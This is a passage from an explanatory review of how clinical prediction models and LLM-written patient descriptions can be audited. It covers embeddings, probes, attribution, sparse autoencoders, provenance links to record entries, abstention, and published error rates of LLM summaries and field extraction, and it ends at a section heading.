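Embeddings do badly on some of the six tests and surprisingly well on others. They fail the readability test. An auditor can trace a whole embedding to the text that produced it, provided the hospital keeps that text, but can't trace an individual number in the embedding to a specific entry.

Accuracy hardly applies, because an embedding makes no statements that could be wrong. Completeness applies to the input. CLMBR-T recognizes codes for only 25% of the clinical events in the UK Biobank, and the rest never reach the model. The Qwen model can take any code that has a text description, but Hegselmann and colleagues gave it only one occurrence of each code. When they kept the first occurrence instead of the latest, the AUROC on laboratory tasks fell from 0.842 to 0.715.

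Adding dates and times to the latest entries didn't improve the overall AUROC, which went from 0.769 to 0.765. Demirel and colleagues put a date on every sodium reading and then pass the filled rubric through the same embedding model. A reviewer of these descriptions might therefore carefully check dates that barely affect the score, although neither group tested this.

Embeddings do best on repeatability. A frozen model gives the same numbers for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, as long as the layout of the text also stays the same. Hegselmann and colleagues tried a more structured layout in four formats. The average AUROC hardly changed (0.759 to 0.764), but scores on the laboratory tasks rose to about 0.86, and the score on the chest X-ray task fell from 0.722 to between 0.676 and 0.694. A hospital that changes the format of its serialized records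 would have to validate the model again.

The predictor certainly uses the embedding, because it has no other input. To find out which parts of the record matter, Hegselmann and colleagues removed one category of codes at a time. Only removing laboratory results made a large difference, mainly on the laboratory tasks. The other categories overlap so much that the model could do without any one of them. This overlap also limits what deletion can prove. If someone removes a diagnosis of diabetes and the score stays the same, the model may still be using an insulin prescription as a sign of diabetes.

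An error in a patient's record is easy to correct, because the model only has to run once more to produce a new embedding. Nobody can edit the embedding directly to change "has diabetes" from yes to no. Changing the serialization means recomputing every embedding and retraining the logistic regression. Computing the embeddings for the benchmark took nearly 22 hours with the Qwen model and about six minutes with CLMBR-T.

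### Probing

Researchers have several ways to get readable information from an embedding. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a known fact, such as whether the patient has heart disease, from the embedding alone. If it succeeds, the embedding contains information about that fact.

The results can vary considerably by diagnosis. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026), a paper on a neural network for health records, reports an AUROC of 0.785 for circulatory disease, but only 0.604 for injury and poisoning, the most frequent group of diagnoses, and results near chance for some others. Probes can do better on images. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, reports that they detect 17 chest X-ray findings with a mean AUROC of 0.873 and 24 bone and joint findings with a mean of 0.895.

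Someone has to choose which facts to probe for and supply correct labels, so a probe can't find a feature that nobody thought to look for. The labels may also be poor. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) warns that diagnosis codes often include entries copied from earlier visits or added for billing.

More seriously, a probe shows what an embedding contains, not how the predictor uses it. A probe may recover a patient's ethnicity from an embedding, but this doesn't show whether the logistic regression gives that information no weight or a great deal. Both the radiology report and the paper on concept centers make this point about their own probes.

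### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, apply a common method, Integrated Gradients, to a model developed on data from 75 million patients. The method starts from an uninformative input x′ (all zeros, in their case) and moves in small steps to the patient's real input x. At each step it measures how much a small change in each input would change the prediction F, and adds up the results:

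IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the uninformative input to 1 at the real one. The shares add up to the difference between the predictions for these two inputs.

Suppose a model's score is x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the patient takes a thiazide and x₂ is 1 if an earlier sodium was low. A patient with both factors scores 1, and the method gives each input a share of ½. The shares are correct, but a model that adds half a point for each factor would give the same ones, so the reader can't tell from them that neither factor has any effect alone.

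In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that scores for single measurements do not show how several variables change together over time.

Du and colleagues find that the high-scoring codes often match known risk factors. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the scores are plausible, since a model that relies on a strange shortcut would still give some weight to age and smoking. The researchers also reduce the scores of rare codes to bring out the informative ones, which could hide a rare code that determines the prediction for a few patients.

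Tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the model can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two accepted criteria favor opposite explanations of the same output. One criterion measures whether the highlighted inputs are enough to support the prediction, and the other measures whether the prediction depends on them. If a low sodium result appears twice in the record, one copy is enough to support a prediction of low sodium, but removing that copy doesn't change the prediction.

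Correlated inputs make feature rankings unreliable even when every input has a name. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. With boosted trees, the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. The readable table in Demirel and colleagues' hyponatremia rubric has this problem too, because it has separate fields for the last sodium and the lowest sodium in 90 days, which are the same reading in the synthetic case.

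### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a list of concepts in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for them itself. It is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and learns the dictionary by trying to rebuild the original embedding as closely as possible. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, use one common version:

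z = TopK(W·h + b), ĥ = V·z + c

Here h is an internal representation of 384 numbers and z is a list of 3,072 features. TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the others to zero. ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Researchers then name a feature by looking at which inputs activate it. One feature in this study responds to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, along with a high white cell count.

The results should make an auditor cautious about names like that. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the features reappeared. The features also lost information. On the first 48 hours of data from one Boston hospital, they predicted death with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original representation and 0.864 for simple counts of events. On data from a large group of other hospitals, the loss was small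 (0.871 against 0.880).

The researchers also tested whether the model used the features tied to a high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. They switched these features off to see whether this changed warfarin's effect on INR in the model's simulated patients. The change never fell clearly outside the range that switching off random features produced.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, laboratory results and radiology reports, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B to embed the reports. Of 4,285 features, 397 predicted at least one later disease under a strict statistical threshold. Of these links between features and diseases, 69% held up in new patients from the same site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, where the team could test only images and reports, 55% held up.

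Some of the researchers' findings would be useful in an audit. Several features picked out tubes, drains and traces of earlier surgery, which a predictor could use as a stand-in for existing severe illness. After the researchers adjusted for other features and basic facts such as age and smoking, only 27% of the links remained.

But the feature with the broadest predictive power, linked to 96 of 141 outcomes, was an image pattern around the liver and bile ducts that Holland and colleagues couldn't identify. Other features mixed several findings. The researchers couldn't tell whether this mixing came from the embedding, the autoencoder or the patients, in whom some findings often occur together.

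Yeo and colleagues built time into the features, so that each covers a set of variables over a specific period. Four clinicians rated the resulting concepts as plausible, with averages of 4.07 to 4.40, but plausibility is again not the same as accuracy. A language model wrote the concepts' names from summaries of typical patients, so making an embedding readable in this way produces another model-written description, which needs the same six tests as a filled rubric.

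Combining methods doesn't remove the problem either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP, another way of dividing credit among inputs, to 116 autoencoder features. With a linear predictor, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the actual size of the effect of changing a feature. They did not reliably indicate whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

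### Audits that need no readable features

An embedding doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right fields. The hyponatremia rubric has no field for heart failure, but a serialized record would include the diagnosis if it fit within the length limit. The advantage is clearer with images. Nearly half of the high-risk image features that Holland and colleagues found had no consistent counterpart in the radiologists' reports, so a description based on those reports would have missed them.

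Many important audits need only predictions, outcomes and some facts about the patients. A hospital can measure accuracy and calibration, compare subgroups, and check monthly whether performance has drifted. Sainsbury and colleagues compared racial groups this way using the original, unreadable representation. The AUROC was 0.913 for Black patients and 0.875 for white patients, but only 28 of the Black patients died, which is too few to say much about fairness, even with named features.

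A well-designed experiment can explain a result even when the embedding is unreadable. In the UK Biobank, Hegselmann and colleagues' Qwen embeddings scored 0.751 and CLMBR-T scored 0.736. When they restricted the Qwen model to the codes that CLMBR-T recognizes, it scored 0.743, so about half of its small lead came from its larger vocabulary.

The published figures need checking too. *Author Correction* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) fixed a passage about EHRSHOT that had quoted results from the UK Biobank. With eight labelled patients per class, the Qwen embeddings were significantly better than CLMBR-T on four tasks and worse on one. The original passage had given these counts as two and zero.

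### Validation or explanation

It is fair to ask whether anyone needs to understand a model that performs well in careful tests. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They name as figureheads Alex John London, who puts accuracy above explanation, and Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

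London's side points out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium and paracetamol because the drugs worked, and theories about why a treatment should work have often been less reliable than trials. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could also harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

The other side replies that the results of a drug trial carry over to new hospitals much better than the results of a model test do. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A doctor who prescribes lithium also knows which factors went into the decision and can decide against it if the patient is unlike those in the trials.

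Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same comparison for an unexplained model if the developer publishes who was in the training data. They add that a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction, and that many arguments for explainability are based on the false assumption that the AI would decide alone.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that accuracy and interpretability conflict. Hegselmann and colleagues' results partly support her. With all the training data, their count model did significantly better than the Qwen embeddings on three EHRSHOT tasks and worse on two. With eight labelled patients per class, the embeddings did better on eight tasks and worse on none. Restricting a model to simple named counts therefore reduces accuracy when labels are scarce, which is also when Demirel and colleagues' descriptions have their largest advantage.

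Validation is the better basis for deciding whether a hospital should use a model. Neither a readable description nor a plausible list of risk factors can replace a test on the hospital's own patients. But good average performance does not help a doctor decide what to do when a score looks wrong for one patient. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, describes a patient who looks stable but whom a model gives a 73% risk of sepsis within six hours. The doctor has to decide whether to escalate care, and the right choice depends on whether the model has picked up an early decline or a quirk of its training data.

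A description could help this doctor, but only if the score depends on the description's content. If the description mentions a rising heart rate but the score depends on something else, the doctor may escalate with more confidence than the 73% alone would justify.

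## Tracing each statement back to the patient record

An emergency physician with one minute for the record can check a few statements in a description, but only if each one has a *provenance link*, a pointer to the record entry that supports it. The filled rubrics in Demirel and colleagues' examples include a date for each sodium reading, so a reader can look for that day's result. But they don't point to a particular entry, and a hospital patient may have several sodium results on the same day.

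### How to make a link

The work starts before the language model reads anything, because serialization can destroy the information that a link needs. In one of the serialized records that Demirel and colleagues print, two pH values share a line and neither has an identifier. To make links possible, a program has to keep an identifier next to each entry, such as "L4417" for a laboratory result. For every statement it writes, the language model then also returns the identifier and the words it relied on. The program finds those words in the entry and stores:

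- the identifier and version of the entry
- the time of the sample and the time the result became available
- the position of the quoted characters

In an entry that reads "Sodium 131 mmol/L", the value occupies characters 8 to 10. The system needs both the sample time and the result time because a nurse may take a sample before the prediction while the result arrives after it, too late for the predictor to use.

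The identifiers have to be in the text that the model reads. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models by telling them to cite a PubMed number, which identifies a medical paper, for every clinical claim about a set of rare diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different numbers. About 94% of them belonged to real papers, but only 15.3% of the papers were relevant, and most of the others came from unrelated fields. A model given source passages without identifiers produced no verifiable citations. The paper's own system supplied facts with the numbers already attached, and all 203 papers it cited were in the right field.

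A model that makes up record identifiers could produce one that exists but belongs to a different test or another patient. A program can prevent the worst of these errors by rejecting any identifier that was not in the model's input.

### Is the quotation exact?

The simplest test of content checks whether the quoted words appear in the entry, character for character. It needs no language model and gives the same answer every time.

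Current models can usually support their claims with accurate quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines and required a verbatim quotation for every claim. Their test ignored differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and allowed ellipses if the quoted pieces appeared in the right order. Eleven of the models attached a valid quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The weaker models did much worse, and only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed.

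A test for verbatim quotation can reject good evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained a model to quote evidence from hospital notes before assigning diagnosis codes. About 99% of its quotations were verbatim. A doctor would accept some of the failures, such as a misspelling ("Macrosytosis") and "fell from a ladder" where the note had "fall from ladder".

A plain character search can also accept bad evidence. In another of the listed failures, the model wrote "emia" for "anemia". The search would accept "emia" because it appears inside "anemia", but it would also match any other condition that ends in those letters. A minimum length helps with words but could reject valid short numbers, such as "131" from a sodium result. Because "131" could also be a blood pressure or a platelet count, the program should compare the test name and unit as well as the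 number.

The test also depends on keeping the exact text that the model read. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) describes an early version of a system that scored 0.000 on evidence recall in every configuration. This happened because Andrew had recorded the correct passages before a language model paraphrased the notes, and none of the 1,000 passages still matched. A hospital that reformats its notes after storing quotations would have the same problem.

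### Does the quotation support the statement?

An exact quotation may support only part of the claim it is attached to. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. One claim was that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation mentioned the aspirin and the dose but not when to start.

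GPT-5 mini, the model that fills in Demirel and colleagues' rubrics, had the best result, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported. This is encouraging, but quoting guidelines is a different task from filling in a form about a patient.

Most of the details that the quotations didn't support were backed up elsewhere in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections, the supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The original quotations were too short or came from the wrong place. A doctor who has only the quotation can't tell whether an unsupported detail is false or just badly quoted.

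Short claims were also fully supported more often than long ones. Among claims with a valid quotation, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of those under 25 words and 28% of those of 35 words or more. This suggests that the short entries of a filled rubric should be easier to link to the record than the sentences of a patient summary, though nobody has compared the two directly.

Testing support requires judgement, and these researchers left most of it to a language model. They checked it against two of their own number, who each labelled 70 cases. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce.)

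The definition of "support" can change the result more than the choice of judge. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model compare 200 claims from their own system with the abstracts cited for them. The abstracts contradicted 1% of the claims and directly supported 53%, while the rest were on the same topic but went beyond the abstract. The researchers report this as 99% agreement because they count every claim that wasn't contradicted. For patient records, the right standard is the stricter one, which requires a statement to follow directly from the record, because a potassium result doesn't contradict a statement about sodium but can't support it either.

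### Is it the right passage?

A quotation can be exact and support the statement even when there is a better passage elsewhere. To test for this, someone has to mark the right passages in advance. On a set of hospital notes that experts had marked this way, 74.5% of the quotations from Zhang, Ma and colleagues' model shared at least one word with an expert's passage. The figure fell to 54.2% when the shared words had to make up more than half of all the words in the two passages combined. Some of these misses are harmless, because a note may mention the same diagnosis several times.

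Andrew tested a narrower task on synthetic notes, in which a language model had to decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of a treatment, and quote its evidence. On the 379 notes that the model answered and that had a reference passage, the quotations covered 85.0% of that passage on average (recall), and 86.4% of the quoted text fell inside it (precision). The average quotation took up 33.9% of the note.

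These numbers are hard to apply to a real chart. The median note had 33 words, so a third of it is about 11 words, and the model had little text to search. The same model family also located and checked the reference passages, which probably makes the result look better than it should. Good quotations also did not guarantee good answers, since the model got the order right only 66% of the time across all the notes it answered in that run.

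Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had physicians check the evidence extracted for *EviDx*, their diagnostic system. GPT-5.2 had to copy the exact words in published case reports that supported the diagnosis or distinguished it from the alternatives. The team highlighted 515 of these passages in the original text of 100 cases, and three physicians reviewed them. Of the physicians' 1,545 judgments, 91.8% rated the passage as both relevant and useful. By majority vote, they found minor evidence missing in 13 cases and major evidence missing in none, and they reached no majority in four.

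This is the best evidence that doctors find such links useful, but the conditions were easy. A case report is short, and its author has already chosen what matters. GPT-5.2 also had the correct diagnosis when it picked the passages. A model that describes a patient for a prediction has to choose from thousands of entries before the outcome is known.

### Links for the sodium case

Some statements are much easier to link to the patient record than others. The examples below come from the patient summary and filled rubric for the synthetic patient with falling sodium.

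| Statement | Source in the record | What the link leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Last sodium 131 | One laboratory row | Whether there is a later result |
| Sodium fell from 138 to 134 to 131 | Three laboratory rows | Whether there are other readings in between |
| Hydrochlorothiazide started 12 days before the prediction | One prescription row | Whether she took it earlier |
| Mild heart failure | A diagnosis of heart failure, but nothing for "mild" | How severe it is |
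| Thiazides lower sodium most in the first one to two weeks | None, because this is general medical knowledge | Whether it is true, and whether it applies to her |

The 131 is the simplest to check, because a doctor can click on it and see the laboratory row it came from. To check the trend, the doctor needs all three rows, and their dates also confirm that the summary's "24 days" end on the day of the prediction.

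In the phrase "mild heart failure", the word "mild" has no source unless a clinician recorded the severity. If the program links the whole phrase to the diagnosis, "mild" appears to have a source too, which is the same fault as with the 12 weeks in the aspirin example. The program should link only "heart failure" and mark "mild" as the language model's interpretation. It could also link to a heart ultrasound, if there is one, so that the doctor can judge the severity.

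Words such as "last", "started" and "lowest" imply that the record has no later, earlier or lower entry, so an auditor has to search all her sodium results to confirm that the 131 was the last one.

### When there is nothing to cite

Another of Demirel and colleagues' example rubrics, for heart attack, contains the entry "Diabetes: No (A1c date unknown)". A1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. The "No" could have several origins. A clinician may have written "no history of diabetes", which is easy to quote. The record may instead contain a normal A1c result, which the reader can check, although "No" is then an inference from that result. Or the record may not mention diabetes at all.

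A patient with a recent normal test probably doesn't have diabetes, but an untested patient may well have it. A record with no test result is also ambiguous, because the patient may have been tested at another hospital. A careful description would distinguish "no", "not documented" and "not looked for".

The same rubric includes "eGFR: No data" for a kidney test and "Family history of premature CAD: Unknown" for heart disease in relatives, so the format allows such distinctions, but the language model may not apply them consistently. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested this with 17 yes/no items from hospital discharge summaries. The model had to answer "yes" for items affirmed in the note, "no" for items explicitly denied, and "not documented" for items not mentioned.

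Murin wrote the same instructions in three different ways and compared the answers. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.69 with a small model and 0.68 with a larger one. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The answers mostly agreed on whether a finding was present, but often differed on whether the note recorded it as absent or didn't mention it. Murin had no reference answers to compare with, so the study can't show which version was right.

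A rubric can reduce the problem by accepting "no" only with a quotation that includes the negation. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes a labelling scheme in which annotators highlight the name of the event and record the negation separately. Where possible, they leave negating words out of the highlight, such as "no evidence of" in "CT scan found no evidence of intracranial bleeding". This works well for training data, but if a hospital used such highlights as provenance links and lost the separate label, a doctor would see only "intracranial bleeding" as the source, and the quotation would still pass the exact-match test.

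To support a statement that something is "not documented", the program can store the details of a search instead of a quotation. It records which entries and dates it searched, what it searched for, and that it found nothing, so anyone can repeat the search. This is reliable for coded laboratory results, and a second search for test orders helps to distinguish "not looked for" from "ordered, but no result". It is less reliable for notes, because a search for "diabetes" would miss "T2DM" (type 2 diabetes mellitus).

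### Getting a model to say nothing

The language model also has to leave a field empty when the evidence is missing. Andrew's system enforces this with an abstention rule, which withholds an answer if the model reports no relation, if the quotation isn't in the note, or if the quotation is shorter than ten characters or 3% of the note. The system also prompts the model up to three more times in different words and withholds the answer if fewer than half of the replies agree.

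The rule's apparent early success came from the language model reacting to a sentence that Andrew added to 579 notes. The sentence stated that the necessary information was missing, but Andrew left the rest of each note unchanged, so the evidence was still there. The model had answered 58.9% of these notes before the sentence was added and answered none afterward.

Andrew then removed the evidence without any notice. In the 238 notes with the cleanest removals, the model still answered 27.7% of the time, down from 75.6%. Light rewriting that kept the evidence had almost no effect, so the model was responding to the missing evidence. Part of the drop may reflect how the notes were selected, because the same model had helped decide which removals were clean. In another 269 notes, where some indirect hints remained, the model answered as often as before the removal, but its accuracy fell from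 85.1% to 38.4%, just above the 35.4% it would get by always giving the most common answer.

A smaller model, BioClinicalBERT, did worse. Andrew had trained it to abstain using notes with an explicit statement that evidence was missing. When evidence was missing without such a statement, the model answered all 81 test notes, and its accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 59.3%.

Real patient records rarely indicate what information is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, discusses one possible reason language models have trouble noticing missing information: their attention mechanism works on the words in the text, and a gap contains no words. In earlier work on simpler texts, marking the gaps with placeholders helped. A rubric with a fixed field for each item provides a kind of placeholder, which may be one of its advantages over a free-form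 summary, but it helps only with items that someone thought to include.

### Storing the links

Hospitals already have a standard format for this kind of information. HL7, an organisation that develops standards for health data, publishes FHIR, in which every laboratory result, prescription or document is a separate *resource* with its own address. One type of resource, called Provenance, describes where other resources came from. Its main fields are:

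- *target*: the resource that somebody or something created or changed
- *agent*: the people, organisations or software involved
- *activity* and *recorded*: what happened, and when the system logged it
- *entity*: the material used, with a role such as "source" or "quotation"

In the sodium case, the target could be the filled rubric, the agent would be the language model with its version number, and the entities would be the three sodium results and the prescription.

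By default, Provenance links the whole rubric to a list of sources without showing which source belongs to which line, and a doctor needs that detail. A hospital can add it by storing each line as a separate resource or by using an extension that identifies one element of the rubric. A laboratory result is small enough to link to directly, but a clinical note is usually a single document, and Provenance has no standard field for the character positions of a passage within it. The program has to keep those positions in an extension or in its own database. Provenance also records the links the software reports without checking that they are correct.

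Each link also needs to point to the version of the record that the language model read. Suppose the laboratory discovers a mix-up and corrects the 131 to 137. A link to the latest version would lead to 137 and make the description look like the model's error. The hospital can also follow the links in reverse to find every description that used the wrong value, which would be very hard without them.

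Andrew's system keeps this history by never overwriting an earlier answer. It stores a withheld answer as its own entry, with the reason, so that an auditor can distinguish it from a field nobody filled in. European law requires logs for some AI systems, but a log of events doesn't necessarily connect a statement to its source.

Andrew merged repeated mentions of the same fact, which reduced the stored data to 77% of its original size without losing any links. Keeping only the two latest mentions of each kind of fact reduced it to 58%, but lost more than 40% of the links and left 53% of queries about a given date unanswered.

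### When the record itself is wrong

A provenance link shows that a statement matches the record, but the record itself can be wrong about the patient. If a nurse draws blood from a vein just above a glucose drip, the fluid dilutes the sample and the measured sodium is too low. The sodium value of 131 would then be wrong, even though its link would pass every test in this section.

Copied notes are harder to spot. Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one. Suppose a patient stops taking hydrochlorothiazide in March, but the line "takes hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg daily" stays in her notes until June. A link to the June note would show an exact quotation that fully supports the statement and has a recent date, even though the statement is out of date. If the system finds the line in five notes, one old observation and its four copies may look like five separate confirmations.

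A program can search for the earliest note with the same wording and show its date next to the recent note's date. It can also compare the notes with the prescriptions. Neither method can show for certain whether the sentence is out of date, since a doctor may have asked about the drug each time and left the sentence unchanged because it was still true.

Some diagnosis codes are also hard to trace back to the patient record. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had a language model search hospital discharge summaries for evidence behind 1,765,371 code assignments. It returned a supporting passage for 78.2% of them and found none for 20.6%; the program couldn't read the remaining answers. The 78.2% overstates how many codes had support. When a model later screened the initial collection of passages, which also included dictionary terms, it judged that only 77% of them supported their codes.

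A code without a supporting passage may still be correct. The people who assigned the codes had the whole chart, while the public dataset contains only the discharge summaries, and the language model may also have missed a supporting passage. A description built from codes would make them all look equally certain. Each statement could always link to its code, but a link to the clinical evidence behind the code is more useful, and the model found no such evidence for about one code in five in this dataset.

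## Errors and instability in the descriptions

A provenance link lets a doctor check one statement about one patient. A hospital that produces thousands of descriptions also needs to know how often such statements are wrong, and whether the language model would write the same description if it were given the same record again.

### Kinds of error

Researchers often call any unsupported content a *hallucination*, but the word covers several kinds of error that need different checks. The table shows hypothetical mistakes in a description of the 72-year-old woman with falling sodium.

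| Error | Example | Where a checker has to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A fourth sodium reading of 128 | The laboratory results |
| Omission | No mention of hydrochlorothiazide | The whole record |
| Unsupported inference | "Thiazide-induced hyponatremia" as a diagnosis | The diagnoses, followed by a doctor's judgement |
| Wrong time or order | The thiazide starts before the first sodium reading | The dates of both entries |
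| Wrong negation | "No nausea", although her last visit mentions it | The exact wording of the entry |
| Wrong detail | 50 mg of hydrochlorothiazide instead of 25 mg | The prescription |

Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as an error. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to summarize 31 phone calls about transferring patients with a suspected heart attack. One summary included a diagnosis that nobody on the call had stated: hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Reviewers marked it as a hallucination, although it was a reasonable inference because the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state. Agreement between the two reviewers of each summary was slight, with an average kappa of 0.19.

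Other mistakes in these summaries were less debatable. Several times, GPT-4o listed a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven contained times that nobody had stated.

Inferences matter more in a table of features than in a summary. A doctor who reads "hepatic encephalopathy" next to "cirrhosis" in a summary can guess that the first was inferred from the second, but in a yes/no column an inferred diagnosis looks the same as a documented one.

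### Error rates in summaries

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 experimental set-ups. Doctors checked all 12,999 sentences and found unsupported content in 191 (1.47%). Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were wrong negations, and the rest misstated a context or a cause. The doctors rated 44% of the 191 as major errors, which could change the diagnosis or treatment.

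The doctors also checked 49,590 transcript sentences for omissions and found 1,712 (3.45%) with relevant content that the notes had left out. They rated 17% of these omissions as major. The omission and hallucination percentages have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. The notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones each.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) counted the summaries that had errors, not the sentences. GPT-4 summarized the notes from 100 emergency visits, and 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% left out something relevant and 10% contradicted the note. Only 33% had no errors. In one summary, GPT-4 reported a negative bedside test for dizziness as positive. In another, it gave the interim plan from a shift handover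 as the final plan.

These results look far worse than 1.47% in large part because they count notes with errors rather than sentences with errors. The notes that Asgari and colleagues checked had about 29 sentences each. If every sentence had a 1.47% chance of a hallucination, independently of the others, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The emergency notes also had gaps where software had removed identifying details, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled a gap with a guess. A hospital that uses its own unredacted records would avoid that problem.

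Doctors also make mistakes in summaries, so a reference written by a doctor can contain errors. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of 70 simulated primary care records by GPT-4 and by doctors. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each summary noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They rated the doctors' summaries as more likely to omit something important.

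All three studies used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. Smaller open models could do much worse on specialized text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, from November 2025, reported hallucination rates of 23% to 25% when such models summarized reports of a procedure that removes clots from brain arteries. The most common hallucination was naming the wrong side of the body for the blocked vessel.

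### Error rates in fields

A model has less room to invent things when it fills in a field than when it writes a paragraph, and the 2026 results for fields are mostly good. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for the simplest sections and Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the rest. Three doctors compared a sample of the output with the original text and made 13,744 judgements about single items.

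The doctors recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes (such as a dose or category), 42 changes of clinical meaning and 14 fabrications. A reviewer who reads only the completed fields would be unlikely to notice the omissions.

Two other studies from January 2026 tested models that a hospital can run on its own computers. *Dementia-R1* (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B to look for scores on three dementia scales in clinical notes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) used gpt-oss:20b to fill in fields from ultrasound reports on endometriosis.

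| Field | Model | Study | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications on admission | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Schwethelm and colleagues | 99.3% |
| Dementia scores | Qwen2.5-14B | *Dementia-R1* | 98.2% |
| Dates in ultrasound reports | gpt-oss:20b | *Who Fails Where?* | 97.3% |
| Discharge medications | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Schwethelm and colleagues | 97.2% |
| Past medical history | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Schwethelm and colleagues | 95.2% |
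| Numbers in ultrasound reports | gpt-oss:20b | *Who Fails Where?* | 92.7% |
| Important test results | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Schwethelm and colleagues | 92.2% |

Dates in ultrasound reports probably appear in predictable places. Dates were much harder to extract from the cancer patients' documents in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), which covers 60 variables. Accuracy was above 95% for laboratory values but ranged from 40% to 95% for exact dates, depending on the kind of date. Allowing an error of one month raised date accuracy by up to 45 percentage points. An error of that size may not matter for the date of an old diagnosis, but it would make a rubric field for drugs taken in the past 14 days useless.

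Some numbers can be shown without a language model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a system built by hospitals in Taiwan, whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The hospitals tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so the system now shows the recorded vital signs directly. A rubric could do the same with sodium, which already has a code, a value and a unit.

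Better instructions can reduce errors. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write into fixed fields, several rounds of changes to the prompt cut major omissions from 61 to 0 over 25 notes. But an extra step can add errors. When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, it produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for a structured prompt without that step. Pipelines that pass a record through several rewrites may carry a similar risk, though this evidence comes from one old model.

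*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 revisions to the prompts for writing discharge summaries of newborns in intensive care. Omissions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 per patient on a 72-field rubric. However, gpt-4o-mini both wrote and graded the summaries, so its grading may have missed some of the details it had left out.

### What a small error rate means

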